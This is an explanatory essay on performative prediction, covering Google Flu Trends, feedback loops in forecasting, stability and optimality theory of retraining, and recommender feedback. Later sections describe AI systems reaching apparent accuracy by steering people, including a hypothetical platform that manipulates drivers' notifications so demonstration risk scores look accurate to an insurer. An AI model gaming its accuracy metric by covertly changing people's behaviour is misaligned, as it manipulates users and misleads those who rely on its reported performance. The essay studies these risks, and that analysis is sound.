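# How AI systems that influence behaviour distort their own predictions

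## How can a prediction change what it predicts?

A predictive model is a program that estimates an unknown outcome from recorded data. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, and video sites use them to estimate what a visitor will watch. When people see a model's outputs, or institutions act on them, people's behaviour often changes. The records of that behaviour change too, so the model goes on to learn or predict from data that it helped to produce. The standard theory of machine learning does not account for this, because it assumes that a model's outputs do not affect the data, just as a weather forecast does not affect the weather. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on this problem, calls predictions "performative" when they influence their own target.

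### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, a service that Google ran from November 2008 to August 2015, shows how hard such errors are to trace. It was meant to estimate flu from searches every day, two weeks before the official figures came out (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013, *Google Disease Trends*). According to *Algorithmic futures* (Duclos, 2019), engineers compared the fifty million most common search terms in the United States with records from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, on the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness between 2003 and 2008. They kept the 45 terms that matched best. The paired records of searches and doctor visits were the model's training data, the examples engineers use to fit a model's rule.

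Each week the program added up the chosen terms' share of all searches in a region, then used a straight line fitted to the training data to convert that share into a percentage of doctor visits. The conversion was accurate only as long as a given amount of flu went with the same amount of searching as it had in the training data.

Google Flu Trends was fairly accurate for four years. Copeland and colleagues put its average error before the 2012–13 season at 0.30 percentage points. Then, for the week starting 13 January 2013, it estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%. The overestimates had begun earlier. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that the estimate was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

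These comparisons are a little unfair to Google, because they use CDC figures that the agency revised after late reports came in. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, compared Flu Trends with the preliminary CDC figures that officials had at the time. The mean squared error of Flu Trends was about 33 times that of the preliminary figures in 2012–13, and about 2.5 times when that season was left out.

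Copeland and colleagues argued that the overestimates arose because heavy news coverage of a severe season had led worried but healthy people to search for information about flu. Their software already removed sudden spikes, which tend to last three to seven days after a news story, but it let through a surge that lasted all season. Lazer and colleagues called the evidence for this explanation "tenuous". They doubted that the coverage exceeded that of the bird flu scare of 2005–06 or the swine flu pandemic of 2009, and the coverage could not explain why estimates were already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012.

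They hypothesised that changes to Google's search engine were partly responsible. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting additional search terms to users. In February 2012 it announced that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone who typed "flu" out of curiosity might click on a suggested search for flu treatments, adding to the count of flu-related searches without being ill.

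Nobody has established that this happened on a large enough scale to matter. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, did rise and fall with the errors, which fits the hypothesis. But worried newspaper readers would have made many of the same searches. A direct test would need the model's list of search terms and a comparison of users who did and did not see the suggestions, and outsiders had neither. Lazer and colleagues claimed only that Google's changes to its search engine were "likely, at least in part" responsible for the errors, alongside its decision not to feed recent CDC reports into the model.

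Google's own figures are consistent with either explanation. Its engineers had left the model unchanged since 2009. When they retrained it on more recent data, the estimate for that worst week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%. So perhaps two-fifths of the error arose because the link between searching and illness had changed, for whatever reason, since the last update.

The suggestions that may have done the damage came from Google's search engine, not from the flu model. Duclos describes how the model's own estimates could have distorted later ones. News outlets reported Flu Trends' record estimates, readers searched in response, and their searches pushed up the next estimates. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data from which it later learns or predicts. Duclos cites headlines from the time but no measure of how many searches they caused, so the loop is plausible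 but its size is unknown.

Doctors kept counting patients, which gave Flu Trends a great advantage. Their counts exposed the error and could also have been used to correct much of it, even if nobody knew its cause. When Kandula and Shaman fed the previous three weeks of CDC and Flu Trends figures into a standard statistical model, the mean squared error for 2012–13 fell from 5.75 to 0.62.

A recommender system selects or ranks items for a person, generally by predicting how that person will respond, and its makers also judge it by that response. If the recommendation changed the response, they usually have no outside check, like the doctor's count, that would reveal it.

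### Three routes to distortion

Most obviously, a prediction can change what it predicts by changing behaviour. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the borrower struggles with the higher payments and defaults. The default then enters the records as a correct prediction.

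An output can also change which behaviour is recorded, even if nobody behaves differently. If the bank refuses the applicant altogether, it will never learn whether that person would have repaid, and the data for the next round of training will contain only people whom the earlier model approved. If the model was wrong about some group, the refusals keep the cases that would reveal the error out of the data.

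Finally, the people whom a system judges may change their data to influence its output, which researchers call strategic behaviour. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a patient who knows that a hospital gives extra follow-up care to "high-risk" cases may exaggerate symptoms in the discharge interview. Flu Trends was exposed to this behaviour from the start. When the service launched, the *New York Times* printed one of the search terms in the model, and Copeland and colleagues saw traffic on that term rise at once. Readers were presumably curious, but anyone could have searched for the term deliberately to shift the estimate, so Google kept its list of terms secret.

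One system can have all of these problems at once, and they need different fixes. For example, a lender can fill in the missing records by lending to a few applicants the model would reject, but this doesn't fix an interest rate that causes defaults.

### Predictions that come true and predictions that defeat themselves

When a prediction changes behaviour, it can push the outcome towards what was predicted or away from it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an everyday example of each. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up, so the prediction is self-negating.

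Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to detect than self-negating ones. Suppose 10 in 100 visitors to a site would watch a certain video without any promotion, but a model predicts 30. The site moves the video to the top of the page, and 30 people watch it. The record now matches the prediction, so retraining on it will preserve the mistake. The mistake can go unnoticed for years because the record doesn't show what people would have done without the prediction. In the road example, the traffic service may have been right about what would have happened if it had published nothing, but drivers responded to the forecast and it turned out wrong. Engineers notice this kind of error because it shows up in the data.

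### Can a public forecast be right?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that this problem made economic forecasting impossible. In a 1928 book, he argued that people would act on any forecast published with enough authority, and that their actions would change the economy and make the forecast fail. He thought natural events were different, because predicting an eclipse does not affect it. He illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to ride to Dover, Moriarty can predict this and wait for him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can foresee that too, in which case Holmes should ride to Dover after all, and so on without end.

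Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) offered a reply in *The Predictability of Social Events*, as did Herbert Simon, writing separately that year about election forecasts. They accepted that a public forecast changes the outcome, but asked whether some forecast would still come true after people reacted to it.

The argument is easy to follow when the forecast is a single percentage, such as the share of drivers who will take a certain bridge. Each forecast that the traffic service might publish would lead to some actual share of drivers taking the bridge. That share cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. So if the actual share changes gradually, with no jumps, as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, it starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it, and the two must be equal at some point. Mathematicians call this a fixed point.

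Suppose 80% of drivers would take the bridge if the service forecast no traffic, and each percentage point in the forecast lowers that share by 0.6 points. If the service forecasts 80%, only 32% take the bridge. A forecast of 50% turns out to be correct, because it lowers the share by 30 points, from 80% to 50%.

The proof depends on the condition "with no jumps". Holmes has only two stations to choose from, and a published prediction of either one sends him to the other, so no correct public prediction exists. Real election results also change in steps, because votes are whole numbers, but if a small change in the forecast sways only a handful of voters, some forecast will be wrong by no more than that handful. Morgenstern's objection is therefore strongest when a few people make all-or-nothing choices and weakest when a large crowd changes its behaviour gradually.

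Even when a correct forecast exists, forecasters may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that a forecaster would have to know how people would react to every possible announcement, including how far they would believe it, and may never learn this. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that when the economy involves uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. Repeated retraining is one way to approach a fixed point without knowing people's reactions in advance, but it does not always reach one.

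There may also be more than one fixed point. In a bank run, depositors do whatever they expect other depositors to do, so "nobody will withdraw" and "everybody will withdraw" would each come true if everyone believed it. Palacio-Vera finds that in groups like this, a forecaster whom everyone believes can make a correct public prediction even if they couldn't have made a correct private one. The 1954 result shows that accurate public forecasts are still possible, but their accuracy is no longer good evidence that the forecaster understood anything, because the forecast itself may have determined which outcome occurred.

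### Influence and manipulation

All of these cases involve influence, but not necessarily manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses manipulation using four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward or reduce its error in training. For example, a recommender trained to maximise viewing time could increase it by steering people into a long video series that they keep watching only because they have already spent hours on it. Having this incentive does not mean that a system will influence people, because it may never discover the behaviour that would improve its results.

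Intent is meant to separate a steady pattern from an accident, such as a harmful recommendation that a program made once at random. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. They make no claim about whether the system has a mind, and they concede that researchers have no agreed way to measure this kind of intent.

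Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which people know about and accept, and from coercion, which they know about but do not accept. It is hard to decide what people need to know for influence not to count as covert. Someone may know that a program ranks the posts on their screen without knowing what it ranks them by.

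Harm requires a comparison with how the person would have fared otherwise. For a social media user, it is unclear whether that means with a chronological feed, a competitor's feed, or no feed. Removing harm from the definition of manipulation does not help much either. If all deliberate influence counts as manipulation, the definition includes a tutoring program that picks maths exercises to change what its students believe about maths.

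By these standards, the search suggestions seem to have influenced people without manipulating them. Google's engineers wanted a more useful and more profitable search page. Nothing in the flu model rewarded anyone for driving searches up, and the inflated estimates embarrassed the company. Covertness is the only standard that arguably applies, since hardly anyone who clicked a suggested search could have known that the click might count towards a flu estimate.

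A model's predictions can be distorted without any manipulation. This can happen whenever the model relies on a stable link between data and outcome, and something in its own workings or surroundings disturbs that link. The bank that never sees whether its rejected applicants would have repaid can mislead itself without meaning to. Incentives can also favour a model that changes people, even if nobody planned it. Engineers test several versions of a recommender and keep the one that gets the most clicks. That version may have won because it predicted its viewers better or because it changed them, and the engineers can choose it sincerely believing that they have improved its predictions.

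A system's records may not show why its predictions have become more accurate. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems*, observe that when a system repeatedly learns from its users, it becomes difficult to tell whether the system has learned something about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. Any of these could produce the same rise in measured accuracy.

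## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has influenced?

When a model's predictions go wrong because the data have changed, engineers usually retrain it, which means fitting it again on data collected since they last deployed it. Google did this with Flu Trends after its worst season. But if the model helped to change the data, the retrained model will change them again and will soon need retraining too. Over repeated rounds, the model may swing back and forth, diverge, or settle into a stable version, which may still be a bad one.

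### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed the standard theory of this cycle in the paper that named performative prediction. Training a predictive model adjusts its parameters, a list of numbers written as θ. In ordinary machine learning, engineers look for the θ with the lowest risk, which is the average error on a fixed population of data. The error on each record can be, for instance, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome.

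Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed population with a distribution map, D. For any model θ, D(θ) is the distribution of data that would appear if an institution deployed that model. For a bank, D(θ) covers both applicants' records and how often borrowers default, since the model may affect either. The basic theory assumes that this distribution depends only on the current model, so deploying the same model in March and in October would produce the same distribution. This leaves out changes that build up over time, such as a taste a viewer acquires over months of recommendations.

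Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average error of model θ on the data that model φ produces. The error that the institution experiences is the model's performative risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)), which is its average error on the data that it produces itself.

A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that it produces:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every other model θ′

Retraining leaves such a model unchanged, because it is already the best fit to its own data. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

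Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every other model θ′

Stability and optimality differ only in the last term. We test for stability by comparing all models on the data that the current model produced, and for optimality by comparing each model on the data that it would produce itself.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that stability is much easier to check than optimality. Engineers can check stability by collecting data after deployment, retraining, and seeing whether the model changes. To check optimality, they would have to know how every other model would perform on data that nobody has seen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because nothing in the data contradicts the model, even though a better one may exist.

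Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable forecast and an optimal one with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. For example, suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each point added to the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. A forecast of 75% is stable, because it makes the chance of heads 75%. The optimal forecast is about 83%, which has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188) even though it raises the chance of heads only to about 77%. A more lopsided coin is easier to predict, and here that reduces the error by more than the exaggeration increases it. The optimal forecast therefore achieves its lower error by steering, that is, by changing the coin instead of predicting it better. Retraining would move the forecast from 83% to 77% and then towards 75%, which would increase the average error.

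### When retraining converges

The traffic forecast used earlier to answer Morgenstern shows how repeated retraining can settle on a stable forecast. Suppose the service first forecasts that nobody will use the bridge, then publishes each day's actual share of drivers as its forecast for the next day. Its forecasts run 0%, 80%, 32%, 60.8%, 43.5%, 53.9% and approach 50%, the forecast that comes true. Each extra percentage point in the forecast lowers the actual share by 0.6 points, so each forecast is 0.6 times as far from 50% as the one before. If each extra point lowered the share by more than one point, the forecasts would swing further from 50% each day.

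Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. They showed that retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever model it starts from, if

ε < γ / β

The three quantities have the following meanings:

- **Sensitivity (ε)** is how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the data shift by at most ε units. The shift is measured as an "earth mover's distance": if each pattern of data were a heap of earth, this would be the least work needed to turn one heap into the other.
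- **Strong convexity (γ)** is how sharply the error curve bends upwards around the best parameters. If γ is large, a small change in the data cannot move the best model far.
- **Smoothness (β)** limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the error curve. Training follows this slope to adjust the parameters, so if β is large, a small shift in the data can pull them a long way.

For a single forecast with squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. In the bridge example ε is 0.6, so the condition holds.

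Suppose two models, θ and φ, have parameters a distance d apart. The proof bounds how far apart their parameters can be after engineers retrain both models.

1. By the definition of sensitivity, the data that the two models produce differ by at most εd.
2. By smoothness, the slopes of the two error curves therefore differ by at most βεd at any given point.
3. The retrained version of φ is the best fit to φ's data, so the slope of that error curve is zero there. The slope of the error curve for θ's data is then at most βεd at the same point.
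4. By strong convexity, the slope at a distance r from the lowest point of a curve is at least γr. So the retrained φ is at most βεd/γ away from the retrained θ.

One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, retraining is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has exactly one fixed point, the stable model, to which repeated retraining converges from any starting model. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds bring a model at least a thousand times closer to the stable one.

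Perdomo and colleagues also showed that if any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose an event happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 100% and 0%. No forecast is stable in this case, as with Holmes and Moriarty's choice of stations.

Such jumps are common. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the theorem's restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". For example, if doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a cut-off, a tiny change in the prediction can decide whether someone gets treatment and so abruptly change the outcome.

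Retraining can also converge when the theorem does not guarantee it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using the records of 18,357 people. After each round, the simulated applicants altered three items in their records, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. The model converged within a few rounds when applicants made small changes, but not when they made large ones. In a variant where the lender adjusted the model by one small step per round, the model converged when the changes were small, even though none of the settings met the condition that guarantees convergence for that method. The researchers chose the formula for the applicants' responses, so the simulation tests the mathematics and is only weak evidence about real borrowers.

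When εβ/γ is above 1, a stable model may exist but be very hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient solution. If the answer has to be precise, this is true even when the ratio is barely above 1, engineers use squared error, and the data respond linearly to the model. Engineers could try to bring the ratio back below 1 by penalising large parameters (regularisation), which increases γ, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the stable models worth finding.

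Even when retraining converges, the resulting model may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the model's influence is weak enough. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes cases where this guarantee is too loose to be useful, including one in which retraining converges on the worst model available.

In a version with one parameter θ, between −1 and 1, every data point z equals 0.8θ, and the loss, for which lower is better, is θ²/2 − θz. The first model has θ = 1 and a loss of −0.30. On the data that this model produces, the best choice is θ = 0.8, with a loss of −0.32, so retraining seems to help. But once engineers deploy the new model, the data shift and its loss rises to −0.19. Each later round also lowers the loss on the existing data, but deployment then raises it above where it started. The parameter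 shrinks towards 0, where the loss is 0, the highest possible for a model on the data it produces.

### When the model's influence is strong

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for models with a strong influence. Hardt assumes that part of the outcome, called the stable signal, does not depend on the model. On a video site, this might be the quality of a video.

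Suppose the site predicts how many minutes a visitor will watch each video, and displays videos with higher forecasts more prominently. Let s be a video's intrinsic watch time, the average number of minutes people would watch if the forecast added nothing. Let b be the feedback strength, the extra minutes of viewing that result from each extra minute in the forecast. People then watch for s + b f(now) minutes on average, where f(now) is the current forecast. Retraining makes this the next forecast:

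f(next) = s + b f(now)

The forecast stops changing when f = s + bf. If b is between 0 and 1, this happens at

f = s / (1 − b)

and each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance by b.

Now take two videos. Video A has an intrinsic watch time of 10 minutes and a feedback strength of 0.5, perhaps because people click on it whenever they happen to see it. Video B has an intrinsic watch time of 12 minutes but a feedback strength of only 0.2, perhaps because most of its viewers search for it by name. If the site starts with the intrinsic watch times as its forecasts, retraining changes them as follows:

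| Rounds of retraining | Forecast for A (minutes) | Forecast for B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 15 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Many | 20 | 15 |

A overtakes B after one round and stays ahead. Both final forecasts are correct, since people watch A for 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 minutes and B for 12 + 0.2 × 15 = 15 minutes. The site ranks A first even though people would watch B for longer if the forecasts had no influence.

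Whether this is a mistake depends on the site's goal. If the goal is to maximise viewing, A makes better use of a prominent position. But the forecasts are misleading as evidence of which video people like more, and the site can't detect this from its viewing records. Twenty minutes of viewing fits a video with s = 10 and b = 0.5 as well as it fits one with s = 20 and no feedback.

Hardt proves that two rounds of retraining are enough to work out the feedback strength, b. A's forecast rose by 5 minutes and then by 2.5, so b = 2.5 / 5 = 0.5, and the intrinsic watch time, s, is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 minutes. This works only before the forecasts settle, because afterwards there are no changes to compare. The method also needs s and b to stay the same between rounds, which is unlikely on a site whose visitors' interests change from week to week.

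If b is above 1, the forecasts keep growing. With s = 10 and b = 1.1, they go from 10 minutes to 21, 33.1 and 46.4, and reach 185 minutes after ten rounds. The formula s/(1 − b) now gives −100 minutes, an impossible watch time, and each retraining moves the forecast further from it. Real viewing could not keep growing like this because a day has only 24 hours, so the response must stop following a straight line at some point.

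Hardt controls strong feedback with a penalty on large forecasts. Training minimises the squared error plus δ times the square of the forecast, where engineers choose δ. The update and its fixed point become

f(next) = (s + b f(now)) / (1 + δ)

f = s / (1 + δ − b)

For positive feedback, retraining now converges whenever b is below 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the feedback is. With a penalty of 2, the prediction for the runaway video settles at 5.3 minutes.

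The same penalty gives forecasts of 10/2.5 = 4.0 minutes for A and 12/2.8 = 4.29 minutes for B, so B ranks first again. But people watch A for 12 minutes and B for 12.9, three times as long as predicted. The site cannot correct this by tripling the forecasts it uses for ranking, because higher forecasts would increase viewing again.

A smaller penalty might not have restored the order. With a penalty of 1, both videos settle at 6.67 minutes, and with a smaller one A stays ahead. If B's intrinsic watch time were 10.5 minutes instead of 12, the penalty would have to be above 5.5. Engineers need to know s and b to tell how large the penalty must be, but if they knew them, they could rank the videos by s directly.

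Hardt's main result avoids this problem by assuming that b is the same for every item. Each forecast then settles at s times the same number, so the forecasts rank items by intrinsic watch time however strong the feedback is. In Hardt's example, a click on a platform is 90% due to the display ranking and 10% due to the item's quality, and retraining still eventually settles on quality. Rescaling all the forecasts to a fixed overall size after each round also works, even with positive feedback of any strength.

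Feedback in the two-video example is much weaker than 90%, but the ranking is still reversed because the feedback is uneven. Hardt shows that in this case, retraining with a penalty still converges if every item's feedback is safely below 1 + δ, but the forecasts are no longer proportional to the stable signal. A platform that wants to rank by quality therefore needs to know how much feedback varies between items. Hardt's paper consists of proofs and does not measure this variation on any real platform.

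The result also depends on other assumptions:

- The average outcome must be the stable signal plus a fixed multiple of the forecast. Hardt extends the proof to some curved responses, but only with a measure of error that matches the curve.
- Every kind of item must keep appearing in the data. The model may change how often people see a video, but if the site stops showing it altogether, the model can no longer learn that its forecast was too low. The bank that turns applicants away has the same problem.
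- There must be enough data, and a flexible enough model, to fit the average outcome for each item exactly.

If the signal or the feedback changes over time, a large enough penalty still makes the starting model's influence fade, but the forecasts may never settle. Hardt applies similar reasoning to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote, with human-written text as the stable signal.

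This is consistent with the finding that stable models can be very hard to compute. In the hard cases, many parameters affect one another's data, whereas in Hardt's basic model, how much people watch each video depends only on the forecast for that video.

### Accurate predictions that are not worth having

Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a public forecast can come true, but they assumed that outcomes change without jumps. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes this assumption by letting the forecaster choose the forecast partly at random.

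Perdomo's standard of accuracy is calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people given a 70% risk of heart disease develop it. A stricter version requires this within particular groups too, such as smokers or people over sixty. Perdomo proved that a program can learn such forecasts efficiently, however people respond to them. The proof assumes that outcomes lie within a bounded range, and that a forecast can change a person's outcome but not the recorded facts it relies on, such as age or smoking history.

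The method uses existing algorithms that make forecasts one at a time and adjust to the results. These algorithms stay calibrated in the long run even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, and people who react to forecasts cannot be harder to handle than that opponent. The method saves every version of the predictor the algorithm produces and picks one at random for each new person. Halving the calibration error takes about four times as many observations, as in ordinary prediction.

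But calibrated forecasts can be useless. Perdomo gives the example of an event that happens one percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less often if the forecast is higher, so no single forecast is accurate. A program can still be right on average by switching at random between 50% and a forecast very slightly above it, since the event then happens about half the time.

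These forecasts pass essentially every calibration test but are no more informative than saying a fair coin will land heads half the time. Their average squared error is about 0.25, and no fixed forecast the program could make would have a higher one. If it always forecast 0% instead, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01. Retraining would not lead the program to this better forecast. Perdomo also proved that for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, sufficiently calibrated forecasts are performatively stable, so the data they produce give no reason to change them.

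Farina and Perdomo extended the use of randomness to cases where the model changes people's recorded features as well as their outcomes. They call a random mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average error on all the data that the mixture produces. If the error curve is convex (bowl-shaped), some mixture is always as close to stable as one likes, even when people respond to cut-offs and no single model is stable. Under the conditions of the 2020 theorem, engineers can average the parameters of the mixtures their method finds to get a single stable model.

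Finding a mixture takes time because engineers have to deploy each candidate model to see how people respond. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method needs far fewer deployments than earlier ones, and they proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. But the number of deployments still grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A model with a thousand parameters could need thousands of deployments, which would take many decades at a few dozen a year.

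Even an optimal model may not be what an institution wants. In Perdomo's example, always forecasting 100% gives the same small error as always forecasting 0%, although the first makes the event almost certain and the second almost prevents it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate, so that schools can give them extra help. If the event is a student dropping out, a school cares very much which forecast it gets, even though both are equally accurate. Perdomo suggests changing the measure of error to reflect the institution's wider goals, for instance by counting unwanted outcomes as errors in themselves.

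## Can a system seem more accurate because it makes people more predictable?

The coin in the previous section became easier to predict when the forecast made it more lopsided. People can also become easier to predict if a system changes what they do or which of them keep using it. The system's measured accuracy then rises even if its model hasn't improved.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of a new model into two parts. If φ is the model now in use and θ is its replacement, the replacement's performative risk is

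Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The equation holds for any two models because it adds and subtracts the same term. The first term on the right is the new model's average error on the present data. Engineers reduce it through learning, which means finding a model that fits those data better. The part in square brackets is the change in the model's error that results when deploying it changes the data. When this part is negative, some of the model's accuracy comes from steering.

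If the coin's forecaster moves from the stable forecast of 75% to the optimal 83%, the first term is 0.194. This is higher than the current error of 0.188 because 83% fits the current coin less well than 75% does. The part in brackets is −0.011, which brings the error down to 0.183.

The part in brackets can also be positive, as in Miller and colleagues' example where retraining led to the worst model.

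In principle, engineers can measure how much of a new model's accuracy comes from its influence on people's behaviour. They can test the model on existing records before they deploy it and on fresh records afterwards. The difference in accuracy combines the effect of the model's influence with the effect of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as a holiday or a news story. To separate the two effects, they need a comparison group of people whom the new model does not reach.

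Human forecasters who are paid for accuracy face the same temptation. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which forecasters earn the most, on average, by reporting what they believe. Under one such rule, the payment falls as the squared error grows. The guarantee holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, an assumption John McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. Most work on scoring rules still makes this assumption, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

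*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that without that assumption, the rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. An expert paid by squared error would announce 83% for the coin while knowing that the true chance would then be 77%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that the best-paid forecast generally differs from what the expert believes. In simulations of a toy problem, the forecasts were often off by more than 5–10%. For yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence is limited, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues could design rules that bring the best-paid forecast arbitrarily close to one that comes true. They proved that this is impossible when there are more than two outcomes.

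How much a firm can gain by steering depends on how much influence it has. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure this influence as performative power, the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause through any action available to it. Under certain mathematical conditions, the accuracy a firm gives up by learning without steering is at most a constant times its performative power. A firm with none can improve its predictions only by learning. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, personalised predictions increase it, and two firms that offer identical services have none. Performative power limits how much a firm could gain by steering, but a firm with a lot of it may not be steering at all.

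### A platform that makes its predictions come true

Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, describe how a company could use steering to sell predictions. In their hypothetical case, a ride-hailing or social media platform wants to sell risk scores for drivers to an insurer. The two companies agree to measure risk by how often people use the platform's app while driving. The insurer wants to see how accurate the scores are before it buys them, so the platform gives a demonstration:

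1. It takes a model that it has already trained on drivers' records, which predicts each driver's app use seven days ahead.
2. It selects a sample of drivers and shares its predictions for them with the insurer.
3. During the seven days, it changes the number, type or timing of the notifications it sends each driver, to push their app use towards the prediction.
4. At the end of the week, it compares the drivers' actual app use with the predictions and reports the average squared error.

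Shmueli and Tafti call this "predict-then-modify". The platform could automate the third step with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. Here, the reward would increase as each driver's behaviour came closer to the prediction. Shmueli and Tafti point out that a data science team might set this up without meaning to deceive anyone. A team under pressure to reduce prediction error could make that the program's goal, and the program could reach it by changing how the drivers behave.

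They derive a formula for the expected squared error when a platform intervenes in this way:

error = noise + (effect + bias)² + variance

Each term refers to drivers with the same profile, such as those who cover the same distance each day:

- **Noise** is how much these drivers differ from their own average while the platform is intervening.
- **Effect** is how far the intervention moves that average.
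- **Bias** is the drivers' average without the intervention, minus the model's average prediction.
- **Variance** is how much the prediction would change if engineers had trained the model on a different sample.

The formula follows from splitting the gap between a driver's behaviour and the prediction into three parts. The first is the difference between the drivers' average and the average prediction. Without the intervention, this difference is the bias. The intervention moves the drivers' average, so the difference becomes effect + bias. The second part is the driver's deviation from the drivers' average, and the third is the prediction's deviation from the average prediction, which arises because predictions vary with the training sample. These two deviations are independent and average to zero, so when we square the gap and take the average, only the squares of the three parts remain.

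Suppose drivers with a certain profile use the app at the wheel 13 times a week on average, while the model's average prediction is 10. The bias is 3. If the noise is 4 and the variance is 1, the error without any intervention is

4 + 3² + 1 = 14

The platform then sends these drivers fewer notifications, which lowers their average by 3 and also makes them more alike, reducing the noise to 2. The error becomes

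2 + (−3 + 3)² + 1 = 3

The error has fallen by almost four-fifths, although the model and its predictions have not changed. Of the 11 points of improvement, 9 come from moving the average to the value the model had wrongly predicted, and 2 from making the drivers more alike.

An intervention can also overshoot. If the platform lowered the average by 6, drivers would be 3 below the prediction instead of 3 above it, and the squared term would be 9 again. If the model has no bias, moving the average only adds error, so the platform can reduce error only by making drivers more alike. A platform with a crude model therefore has more to gain from steering than one with a good model.

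The formula may understate how much a platform can gain, because it treats the effect as a fixed amount for each profile. If the platform instead pushes drivers towards whatever the model predicts, their behaviour will also follow the quirks the model picked up from its training sample, which can cancel the variance too. If the drivers' average matched the prediction exactly, the error in the example would be 2 instead of 3.

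### What the buyer gets

If the insurer buys the scores, it will use them on drivers who were not in the demonstration. The platform has no reason to adjust those drivers' notifications, so the insurer should expect an error of 14 rather than the 3 it saw. To get an error of 3, it would need the platform to adjust the notifications as well as supply the scores.

The insurer cannot work this out from the demonstration, because a model that doesn't influence behaviour would also have an error of 3 if it had a noise of 2, a variance of 1 and no bias. Perdomo points out that someone who sees only the predictions and outcomes may conclude that a model has no influence and is just very good at predicting.

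Companies often run A/B tests, which randomly assign people to one of two versions of a product and compare the results. Shmueli and Tafti argue that such tests are unlikely to reveal this kind of steering, because both groups would include similar numbers of drivers from the demonstration and the effect would cancel out. A better test would measure the error separately for a random group of drivers whom the platform had not steered, but the insurer would have to trust the platform to carry it out.

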